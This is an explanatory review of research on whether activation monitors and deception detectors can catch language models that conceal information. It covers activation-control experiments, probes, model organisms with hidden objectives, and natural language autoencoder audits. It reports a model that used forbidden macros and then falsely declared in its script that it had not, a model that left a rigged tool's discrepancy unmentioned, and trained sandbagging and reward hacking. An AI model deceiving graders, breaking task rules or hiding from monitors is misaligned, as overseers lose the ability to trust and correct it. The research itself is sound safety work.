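A developer can rule out one cause of misleading activations by never training the model on a monitor's readings. The monitor might still fail if the model could change its own activations during use. Researchers have tested whether language models can do this when asked.

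In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested several of Anthropic's Claude models. He told the model to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while copying out a sentence. In another version, he told it not to think about the word. He then measured how closely the model's activations matched a pattern he had previously recorded for that word.

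Every model represented a word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction. In the newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, the representation had disappeared by the last layer, so it had no visible effect on what the model wrote.

The instruction not to think about a word is more relevant to concealment, and the models followed it imperfectly. Most still represented the word more strongly than unrelated words. The difference in how strongly they represented it under the two instructions was generally larger in the older, less capable models, so the results don't suggest that this kind of control grows with ability. Lindsey thinks the effect may come from the mechanism a model uses when asked to talk about a topic, and may not involve any awareness of its own states. In the same paper,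 the models sometimes noticed concepts that Lindsey had inserted into their activations, but Anthropic describes this ability to introspect as "highly unreliable and limited in scope".

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong et al., 2025) adapts neurofeedback, a neuroscience method in which a person watches a score computed from their own brain activity and tries to change it. The researchers showed Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models up to 256 sentences, each labeled 0 or 1 according to a score computed from the model's activations. One such score came from a probe for morality. They then asked the model to imitate one of the labels.

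When the models wrote their own sentences, their activations moved in the requested direction, especially in bigger models and for scores with a clear meaning. Ji-An and colleagues warn that a model could use this ability to deceive a safety monitor. But a model can imitate the "moral" label by writing a moral sentence, which a monitor would correctly classify as moral. Concealment would require the activations to look moral while the model does something immoral.

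In another test, which comes closer to that, the researchers replaced the model's response with a sentence picked at random and measured the activations on it. The activations still shifted towards the requested label, though much less.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, dispute that this shows control. The model may have been planning a moral sentence when the researchers substituted another one, and its activations could reflect the plan. Anyone reading the conversation could also work out what the labels meant. Aoki and colleagues therefore designed a test in which the text gives nothing away:

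1. The model has to produce the same fixed sentence 50 times, and to raise its score while doing so.
2. After each attempt it receives a score from 0 to 100, calculated by a probe from its activations. Nobody tells it what the probe measures.
3. In some sessions the score rewards one direction, such as positive sentiment. In others it rewards the opposite direction, or is random.
4. If the model can control its activations, they should end up in different places depending on which direction the score rewarded.

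For sentiment at the middle layer, the probe's reading rose over the session whether the score rewarded positive sentiment, rewarded negative sentiment or was random, so repetition alone seemed to cause much of the change. Across four Llama and Qwen models, three topics and five layers, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. Half of the comparisons concerned activations, and half concerned the model's own description of the sentence. Such a difference appeared in 24 of 40 comparisons for sentiment, but in only 8 of 40 for whether a statement was true, the topic closest to deception.

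The differences in average reading between sessions that rewarded positive sentiment and sessions that rewarded negative sentiment were all less than half a standard deviation. A reading from a positive session would therefore exceed one from a negative session at most about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the model had no control. A model with this little control could occasionally push a borderline reading past a monitor's threshold, but couldn't reliably hide a strong signal.

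Aoki and colleagues say that failing their test doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. Their probes were right only 73 percent of the time on average, so the score was noisy. The models also had to learn within a single conversation, with no change to their weights. In one way the test is harder than concealment would be, because a model could have read in its training data that monitors look for deception, and would then not need to discover the target from a score. The test is therefore mainly evidence against the idea that models can learn to beat an unknown monitor by trial and error. It is weaker evidence on whether they can suppress a concept they know by name, which Lindsey's models managed only in part.

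### Has a frontier model hidden from a monitor unprompted?

None of these studies reports a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) hiding from an activation monitor without being asked to, but they were not designed to find one. Lindsey, Ji-An and Aoki all told the models to change something, and no model had information to conceal. The Llama and Qwen models were also well behind the frontier, and the Claude models have since had more capable successors.

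The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that concealment doesn't happen, because successful concealment raises no alarm. To discover a case, developers would need a separate record of what the model did, such as a log of its actions, that shows something the monitor missed. A miss alone would not establish concealment, since monitors also miss things when nothing is hidden. Developers could then run the same task with and without a message telling the model about the monitor. If the model behaved the same way but the monitor's score was lower when the model was told about it, concealment would be a likely explanation.

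Better-known evidence of hiding concerns the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, which a monitor can read. Ji-An and colleagues cite OpenAI work in which reasoning models learned to obscure their written reasoning after training that penalised what a monitor found there. The models did this under training pressure, so it isn't unprompted concealment either. Aoki and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found reasoning models have less control over their written reasoning than over their final answers.

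Results about a model's written reasoning don't carry over to its activations. Control over words doesn't imply control over activations, because a model can leave a thought out of its text while its activations still contain it. Activation monitors exist to catch this case. Even if a model has difficulty controlling its written reasoning, training can still alter its activations without the model controlling the change.

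## Can the methods be tested on deceptive language models directly?

Researchers can find a monitor's individual misses in a log of a model's actions, but they would learn more from a large set of answers already labelled deceptive or honest. They could run a detector on that set and count its errors, as Simon and Zou did with Swiss-Prot. Smith and colleagues argue that no such set exists for strategic deception, and they regard the shortage of confidently labelled examples as the main obstacle to research on deception detectors.

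### Reflex, strategy and role-play

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. Passive deception needs no behaviour. A stick insect, for example, can't stop looking like a twig. Conditioned deception is a response to a cue, as when a threatened opossum plays dead. Tactical deception is an action chosen for its effect on someone else's beliefs, such as a poker player's bluff. Strategic deception by an AI system would be tactical in this sense.

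The same behaviour can often be explained as either conditioned or tactical. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner about needing the toilet. It may have wanted the owner to believe this, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether the dog keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it does, habit is the more likely explanation.

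In experiments on language models, it can also be unclear whether a model is being strategically deceptive. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided whether to grant the loan. The training data rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. Training pushed the model to conceal its bias, but it may have learned a habit of writing more harshly about some applicants without planning to hide anything. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely in such a narrow task. Until someone investigates, nobody can say whether a good detector of strategic deception should flag this case.

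Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is being deceptive. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that the documents were safe, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and pulse. MASK would count this as dishonest, but Gemini may have treated the prompt as a writing exercise, like an actor who speaks false lines without trying to fool the audience. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see certain prompts in real use. The larger and newer models judged most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who would write the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. The questions themselves may have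 made the models more likely to judge the prompts artificial, though.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning, and they conclude that the prompt had probably changed its belief about which model it was. If so, the claim was honest, although it contradicted what Gemini had said in other conversations. It seems less likely that Gemini was merely obeying the prompt, because telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

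Binding sites cause none of these difficulties, because a protein binds zinc at the same position however a researcher words the question.

### Five workarounds and their limits

Smith and colleagues discuss five ways to work around the missing labels. One is to look for statements that the model itself believes to be false, regardless of its intentions. Such statements are easier to produce in experiments than strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and role-play remains just as ambiguous. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may even have learned that the trigger changes the right answer. This approach would also miss deception that uses only true statements, such as a selective summary of a loan application.

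Labels can also come from a model's written reasoning. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is fairly clear. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models, which struggle to deceive in complex ways without writing out their plans. But the method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent. A detector could then score well by picking up words about deception, and nobody would know whether it also detects silent deception.

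Researchers can also create the deception themselves by training a model organism, a language model deliberately given a known flaw. They can train it on invented documents that treat a false claim as fact, hoping it will come to believe the claim. This only works sometimes, so they have to check whether the model believes the claim, which is harder if they have also trained it to deny the belief. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that also affect the model's other behaviour. For example, a model that secretly believes its user is a woman might reveal this in its choice of grammar.

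A fourth option is to study models that act in realistic settings, for example by writing and running code, because their actions may contradict what they say. But such cases have more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in these settings.

Finally, a detector trained on simple lies may happen to work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they object that nobody could confirm it without labelled examples of such deception, and a developer would want confirmation before halting a release because of an alarm.

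### Probes on prompted and trained lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained the best-known deception probe on simple factual statements, paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive, in the hope that it would generalise to more complicated lies. When they tested it on such lies, they reported that it caught at least 96 percent of them while flagging 1 percent of honest answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* and found an error in the code that set the probe's threshold. Correcting the error lowered the detection rate to 73.2 percent.

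Cooney and colleagues then tested this probe and three other detectors on two kinds of lie. For the first kind, they gave models trivia questions they could answer correctly, along with one of 64 prompts that encouraged lying or one of 64 that encouraged honesty. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. The lying prompts instructed models to conceal the truth in their replies but gave them no reason to disguise their activations. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

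For the second kind, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms on two versions of Qwen. One organism secretly believes that the user is a woman, and another deliberately does badly on maths questions asked in English. They built each one as follows:

1. They wrote a description of the hidden behaviour, including how the model should deny it.
2. Qwen answered about 2,000 questions designed for the behaviour, and some ordinary trivia, with this description in its prompt. A second model made small corrections to the answers.
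3. They removed the description and trained Qwen on the corrected answers, including the written reasoning.

The first organism denies knowing the user's gender when asked, although it states in its written reasoning that it does. Cooney and colleagues discarded any denial that lacked clear evidence of the belief in the reasoning. They also tested the belief on unfamiliar tasks, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. Organisms built on the newer Qwen used the gender they had been trained to assume in 78 percent of such cases, compared with 60 percent for those built on the older Qwen. This is good evidence of a belief that affects behaviour. Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of earlier organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

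The table compares the detectors on the two kinds of lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly labels honest, so guessing gives 0.5. The follow-up probe uses the model's activations while the model answers "Did you lie?". The unrelated-questions classifier uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" on 50 questions unrelated to the lie.

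| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75. Its balanced accuracy was close to chance because the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set using ordinary replies, no longer separated the two.

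To check whether training had hidden the lies from the probes, Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the gender secret in the original Qwen models. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were near chance on these models too, so they probably don't work on this type of lie however the model comes to tell it. The follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted models, so training does seem to have caused its lower accuracy on the trained models.

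A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms. But the organisms had been selected for beliefs that were visible in their reasoning, which made the task easier. Cooney and colleagues point out that verification is circular, because builders must detect an organism's lie to prove that it is lying. Every verified organism's lies are therefore detectable in at least one way.

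Training taught these organisms to deny their secrets but didn't penalise them for activations that revealed those secrets. Cooney and colleagues call training against detectors an important next step. Even without such training, they consider current detectors unable to support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95 percent confidence. They think the detectors could more plausibly serve as one tool among several.

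High scores on prompted lies can also have a trivial cause. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) examines a dataset in which a Llama model told 139 lies, 125 of them by denying that it knew an answer. Checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. A probe with a similar score might have learned to detect only that kind of wording, just as attention edges in Geneformer scored well partly because they tracked how variable each gene was.

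### The audit of a hidden objective

An auditor usually doesn't know which lie to look for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic studied this harder case by training a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden objective. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of the reward models that score a chatbot's answers. These included giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

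Builders gave a language model a hidden objective, and teams who didn't know the objective had to find it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that teams succeeded by inspecting sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, among other techniques. This is the closest equivalent to recovering a known binding site in a biological model, because the builders could confirm what the teams found. However, the model was under pressure to conceal its objective in conversation but not in its activations.

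Later work raised doubts about what the SAE had contributed. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, the agent succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the organism, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) warn that the SAE may have mainly served as a complicated search engine for incriminating training data. Such data might not exist in a real audit.

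*AuditBench* (2026) extends this kind of test to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. Their builders trained them not to confess when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but it did best with tools that only sent the model prompts and read its replies. More thorough training against confession made the models harder to audit, although that training, too, acted on what the models said.

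### Traces of narrow training

Model organisms may be unusually easy to read because of how researchers make them. Most get their flaw from fine-tuning (further training) on data about a single subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that such fine-tuning changes a model's activations even on unrelated text.

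They ran each organism and the original model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. For each of the first five positions $j$, they subtracted one model's middle-layer activation from the other's and averaged the result:

$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\mathbf{h}^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\big)$$

If fine-tuning had affected only the model's behaviour on the chosen subject, the average difference in activations would carry little information about that subject. Minder and colleagues translated this difference into words with Patchscope, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model generated text. One model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. For its average difference, Patchscope's ten most likely results included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

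An AI agent that received these results, and could also send each model five prompts, identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of 33 organisms. An agent without the results identified it for only 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. Some of the organisms had been trained to keep a word secret in a guessing game. The others had learned false facts, bad advice or a preference, with no instruction to hide it. None had been trained to keep its activations from revealing the subject.

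Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so a model can do better by representing that subject all the time. When they removed the trace from three fine-tuned models, all three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The broad training that turns a network into a chatbot left little or no detectable trace, so a method that succeeds on these organisms may do much worse on a flaw that arises during ordinary training.

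Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data seemed to be a simple remedy. When the two were mixed equally, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. In one model, though, the mixture also weakened the false beliefs that the training was meant to create.

Szablewski and colleagues found less consistent results. They used seven training methods to give two small models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, because a quirk that shows up more often is easier to find. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk much harder to read in two of eight comparisons, made it much easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

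The origin of the training data mattered more. Szablewski and colleagues trained a different model on one organism's replies, and it picked up the quirk. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, helped identify the quirk in 16.3 percent of attempts on organisms made this way, compared with 41.1 percent on organisms trained in the usual ways. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual data are written in an unnatural style that leaves its own trace in a model, and that training on another model's ordinary replies doesn't leave this trace. They also found that the tools generally worked best when the original model was available for comparison, but an auditor of a frontier model may not have access to the original.

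The quirks were harmless and the models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact success rates may not apply to deception in larger models. But the rates varied greatly with the training method, even though the models had no incentive to hide their quirks. A detector's score on one set of model organisms is therefore a poor estimate of its score on a model whose flaw arose in another way. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking whether a model organism's activations look natural before using it to test a method.

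### Turning activations into text and back

Anthropic has also audited models that nobody had deliberately made deceptive. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which has the same two halves as an SAE but puts a written description in the middle instead of a list of features. It uses three copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy, which stays frozen, processes some text. The researchers record its activation $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer.
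2. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives this activation in its prompt in place of a word, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, sees only these paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Its attempt is $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and improves the reconstructor at the same time.

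The score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\rVert_2^2}$$

A reconstructor that always produced the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions missed 20 to 40 percent of the variation. The missing part could be unimportant, or it could include what an auditor is looking for.

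The score rewards neither truth nor readability, so the two trained copies could have developed a private code that looked like ordinary prose. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning. The readable style comes from an earlier stage of training, in which the verbalizer learned to imitate summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

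The descriptions also contain false details. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Another, about a passage on Korean history, named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many such claims against the original texts and found that general themes were right more often than specific details. Claims were also more reliable if they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. The overall rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. These error rates may not apply to claims about what the model was thinking, which can't be checked against the text.

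### What internal evidence added to Anthropic's audits

Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. In one case, which did not involve concealment, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian long before it began to answer. This led Anthropic's researchers to look for a cause in the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with answers in the original language. That finding holds whether or not the NLA's descriptions are accurate, much as the viral contamination in genome databases could be confirmed without the genome model.

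Another case looked like deception. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model had already worked out 491 before using the tool, and they mentioned deception only at the point where it wrote its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to mislead anyone. A second method, which traces the influence of SAE features on the output, confirmed that the model relied mainly on its own calculation. This kind of evidence could help separate tactical deception from simpler behaviour, although the absence of an earlier plan from the descriptions is weak evidence that there was none.

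A more worrying case comes from the training of Mythos Preview, which had to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. The script alone proves that the declaration was false, but the NLA added a possible motive by describing the line as a way to mislead the grader. None of this reasoning appeared in what the model wrote. Mythos Preview had an incentive to fool a grader that read its output, but no known incentive to hide the plan from a tool that read its activations.

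### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

Anthropic also wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests without saying so. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a simulation in which the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds a secret it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so. Even in runs where it voiced no suspicion, the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

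To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random words from each of the model's responses and had a language model read the NLA's descriptions of them. They counted a response as aware of the test if any description referred to a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware on 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16 percent of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding. It never voiced suspicion in the coding test. The rate of awareness in ordinary conversations with users was below 1 percent.

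No record exists of what Opus 4.6 believed, so the researchers checked whether the measurements rose and fell when the belief should have. They used three comparisons:

- **Tests and real use.** The measure exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 tests. On seven of those, the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 real coding sessions, the measure flagged two, and both were conversations about designing tests.
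- **Altered activations.** The researchers added a pattern to the model's activations, which they had obtained by comparing a prompt that announced a test with one that did not. Adding it raised the measure on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- **More realistic prompts.** They rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to resemble real requests. An exam question in chemistry became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same on every test, though several of the changes were small enough to be chance.

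These comparisons use the approach that Smith and colleagues recommend for beliefs, which is to vary the situation and see whether the evidence changes as expected. They rule out that the NLA produces talk of tests at random, but the verbalizer is itself a capable language model and could be adding its own inferences. If an activation indicates a multiple-choice chemistry question, the verbalizer might infer that the text comes from an exam, even if Opus 4.6 had not. Rewriting the prompts can't rule this out, because it also removes the exam format. Altering the activations avoids that problem, since the prompt stays the same, but it shows only that the NLA can detect a suspicion that researchers have inserted.

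Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their percentages don't measure how strongly the model believed anything. In the blackmail test, the NLA found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. One reason is that 50 words are a small sample of a long response. But even the descriptions of words right next to an open statement of suspicion did not mention it. If an NLA finds no suspicion, that is therefore not strong evidence that the model suspects nothing.

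An experiment on a simpler belief comes closer to showing that a model acts on what the NLA describes. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a hidden note saying that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the NLA's description and used the reconstructor to convert that edit into a change in the model's activations. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it with the public version of the model.

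Opus 4.6 had little reason to hide its suspicions from the NLA in any of these tests, because it is unlikely to have been trained against NLA readings on a large scale. Running an NLA on every word during a full training run would take too much compute.

### The hidden objective without its training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the version of Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that didn't include the documents about the Oxford study, and gave them to an AI agent that could talk to the model but couldn't search its training data. With the NLA, the agent found the objective in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Without it, according to Anthropic, the agent succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and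 read in the NLA's description that adding chocolate was a known bias of reward models.

With the NLA, the agent was at least four times as likely to succeed, but it still failed in more than 85 percent of attempts, even though no one had trained the model to disguise its activations. The verbalizer also started as a copy of that model, which had been trained on the documents about the Oxford study. When a description named the study, the name could have come from the verbalizer's training instead of the activation. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the objective, but it weakens the evidence that the NLA can read an objective from activations.

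The choice of layer also mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained NLAs on a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned some of the individual biases but never the idea that connected them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no such research to help them choose a layer.

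## Which parts of a biological validation carry over?

Some parts of a biological validation carry over to language models better than others. An auditor who applies a method from protein models to a language model has to choose the layer again, even if the formula stays the same. A biological test yields a working technique, experimental controls, general findings about how networks represent information, and measured error rates. The error rates are the least likely to hold for a language model that might conceal something.

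### The technique and its settings

A technique can transfer between biological models and language models if both have what it relies on. Probes and SAEs need only activations, so researchers could take them from language models to protein models. Techniques that rely on conversation transfer less well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, says that alignment techniques developed for language models transfer poorly to biological models. For example, training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests has no obvious equivalent in a model that receives DNA letters.

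The same barrier also prevents biological tests from assessing the natural language autoencoder, one of the main tools in Anthropic's recent audits. The autoencoder uses copies of the model under study to write and read descriptions in English, so in its present form it can't be tested on ESM-2, which was trained on protein sequences.

A method's settings, such as thresholds, carry over less well than its formulas. Cooney and colleagues set a threshold on a language model's ordinary replies, and it failed on trained lies even within that same model, so there is little reason to expect a threshold from a protein model to work on a language model.

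Some techniques also depend on the network's internal states in a less obvious way. Kendiukhov proposes a remedy for a weakness of attention edges in single-cell models. If gene A controls gene B in only some cells, averaging over all the cells dilutes the signal. When the relationship has strength $\rho_1$ in $n_1$ of $N$ cells and is absent from the rest, the pooled score is about

$$\rho_{\text{pool}} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}\,\rho_1$$

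A relationship of strength 0.5 in 100 of 1,000 cells would score only 0.05 when averaged over all of them. Kendiukhov therefore groups similar cells and scores each group separately. On brain tissue, this improved recovery of known regulation by a factor of up to 1.85, while sorting cells into random groups produced no improvement.

The same dilution could affect an audit of a language model that rarely deceives, and grouping similar cases might help there too. But Kendiukhov forms the groups from the model's own internal representation of each cell. If training had made a language model's deceptive cases look like honest ones internally, both would end up in the same group and grouping wouldn't help. A test on scGPT can't reveal this weakness, because nothing in its training pushes such cases together.

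### Controls

Controls carry over best because they test the experiment and require few assumptions about the network. A researcher can shuffle a language model's weights or compare a probe with a simple baseline, as Simon and Zou or Kendiukhov did with biological models.

Kendiukhov's results also show that a control can lead to the same conclusion in different cell types even when scores differ. Attention's performance relative to correlation changed between K562 and RPE1 cells, but the control, a gene's variance, outperformed both in each cell type, with an AUROC of 0.866 in RPE1.

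Most of these controls keep researchers from overrating a method, because they can show that a high score has a trivial cause. They can't explain why a monitor flags nothing. If a model may be concealing something, researchers also need a record of the model's behaviour that doesn't come from the monitor.

In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model collects its reward without properly doing the task. They included monitors in the training objective. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, the monitor's median score was zero at the end of every run, but some of the resulting models hacked in a small share of cases and others almost all the time.

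One of Zhou and Tao's probes failed for a simpler reason. Its score was at its minimum from the first recorded training step, although every run with it ended in reward hacking. They trace this to a mismatch between the text position where the probe had worked in validation and the one where its score was read during training. A positive control, which tests the probe on a known case of hacking under the exact training conditions, could have caught this error. It would not have distinguished the runs with different seeds, because that required examining the models' behavior.

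### Findings about how networks represent things

Research suggests that biological models and language models both spread most concepts over many neurons, that linear probes can read many of these concepts, and that components interact. This agreement makes it more likely that the findings come from the architecture and training the networks share. Other findings differ. Kendiukhov found no small set of attention heads that Geneformer's predictions of gene responses depended on, and contrasted this with language models, where researchers have linked particular heads to grammar or meaning.

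What researchers know about linear probes comes mostly from networks whose training put no pressure on the concept being read. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, examine what such pressure does. At Goodfire, they trained image classifiers, medical imaging models and language models of up to 32 billion parameters with penalties based on the models' internal representations. They describe three ways in which a concept can escape the probe used in training:

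- **Drift.** The concept moves to a different direction in the activations. The old probe fails, but a new linear probe can find it.
- **Erasure.** The layer no longer contains the concept.
- **Nonlinear encoding.** Linear probes can't read the concept, but the layer still contains it and the model may still use it.

An invented example shows how the third can happen. Suppose two numbers in the activation, $z_1$ and $z_2$, are each 1 or −1. They are equal when the concept is present and opposite when it is absent, and in both cases each number is positive half the time. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of them, so its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than guessing. A probe that multiplies pairs of numbers would detect the concept perfectly, because the product $z_1 z_2$ is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent.

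Fel and colleagues found a similar effect in image classifiers trained on bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. Two standard methods for removing background information from the activations could leave some that linear probes missed but a probe using products recovered.

Most of their other results are more encouraging. A newly fitted linear probe recovered the concept in most settings. The original probe stayed largely reliable when training used its score only as a number. When training also backpropagated through the score to adjust the activations, the original probe for reward hacking became much worse, even though the hacking had decreased, but a refitted probe worked.

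The finding that linear probes can read many concepts seems to hold under moderate pressure if researchers can refit the probe. Refitting needs labelled examples from the changed model, which researchers lack for strategic deception. Fel and colleagues call what they observed "circumvention" rather than "obfuscation" because "obfuscation" suggests an intent to conceal, which training doesn't have. Their results don't settle what a model with information about its monitors could do.

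### Error rates

A detection rate is measured for a particular combination of detector, network, concept and test data. Going from binding sites in ESM-2 to deception in a language model changes all of these except the detector.

Smaller changes than that have large effects. Szablewski and colleagues used another model's replies to teach some of their model organisms a quirk. The activation oracle identified the quirk in 28.9 percent of attempts when that other model had been trained on example conversations, but in only 5.6 percent when it had been trained on preferences between pairs of replies. Changing the order of the training data made little difference for the one quirk they checked, so chance is unlikely to explain such gaps. Switching to another base model sometimes changed which training methods left the most readable quirks. Szablewski and colleagues warn that a technique validated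 on one base model needs further tests on others.

They also tried SAEs, which have produced some of the best results on protein models, but found so little valid signal that they left SAEs out of their main comparison. SAEs might do better on larger models or less trivial behaviours, but no one could have predicted this failure from Simon and Zou's success with ESM-2.

Researchers could correct for a new network or a new concept by measuring the rate again on labelled examples. They can do the same for concealment only if they know which cases are concealed, and ordinary tests on biological models contain no concealed cases.

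An auditor also cannot treat the biological detection rate as an upper limit. The rate for deception could be higher or lower, because deception might be easier to read than a binding site if the model doesn't conceal it, but much harder if it does.

Error rates are the least reliable part of a validation to carry over because people use them in place of a new measurement. An auditor can rerun a technique on a language model, repeat a control and check whether a general finding still holds. But an auditor who uses an error rate from ESM-2 without checking it needs the rate to be about the same on the language model, and the evidence from language models suggests that it won't be.

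### A filter, but not a certificate

Advocates of biological testbeds can argue that the tests are useful even if their error rates don't carry over to language models, because a method that fails on a model that hides nothing shouldn't be trusted on one that might hide its reasoning. This argument supports using biological tests to reject methods that fail, but not to certify those that pass.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 candidate methods would work on a language model that hides its reasoning. If 90 percent of those 20 and 40 percent of the other 80 pass a test on a biological model, 50 methods pass. Of these, 18 would work, or 36 percent, compared with 20 percent before the test. Of the 50 that fail, only 2 would work, or 4 percent. Failing the test is therefore strong evidence against a method, but most methods that pass still wouldn't work.

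A method's failure on a biological model counts against using it on language models only if the cause is present in both. The interactions that distort patching scores in scGPT were later found in GPT-2 as well, so the biological test gave a useful warning. Attention edges added nothing beyond gene variance, but this result is less informative because it depends on a property of gene-expression data with no clear equivalent in text. Someone who rejected all attention analysis because of this result might discard a method that works on language models.

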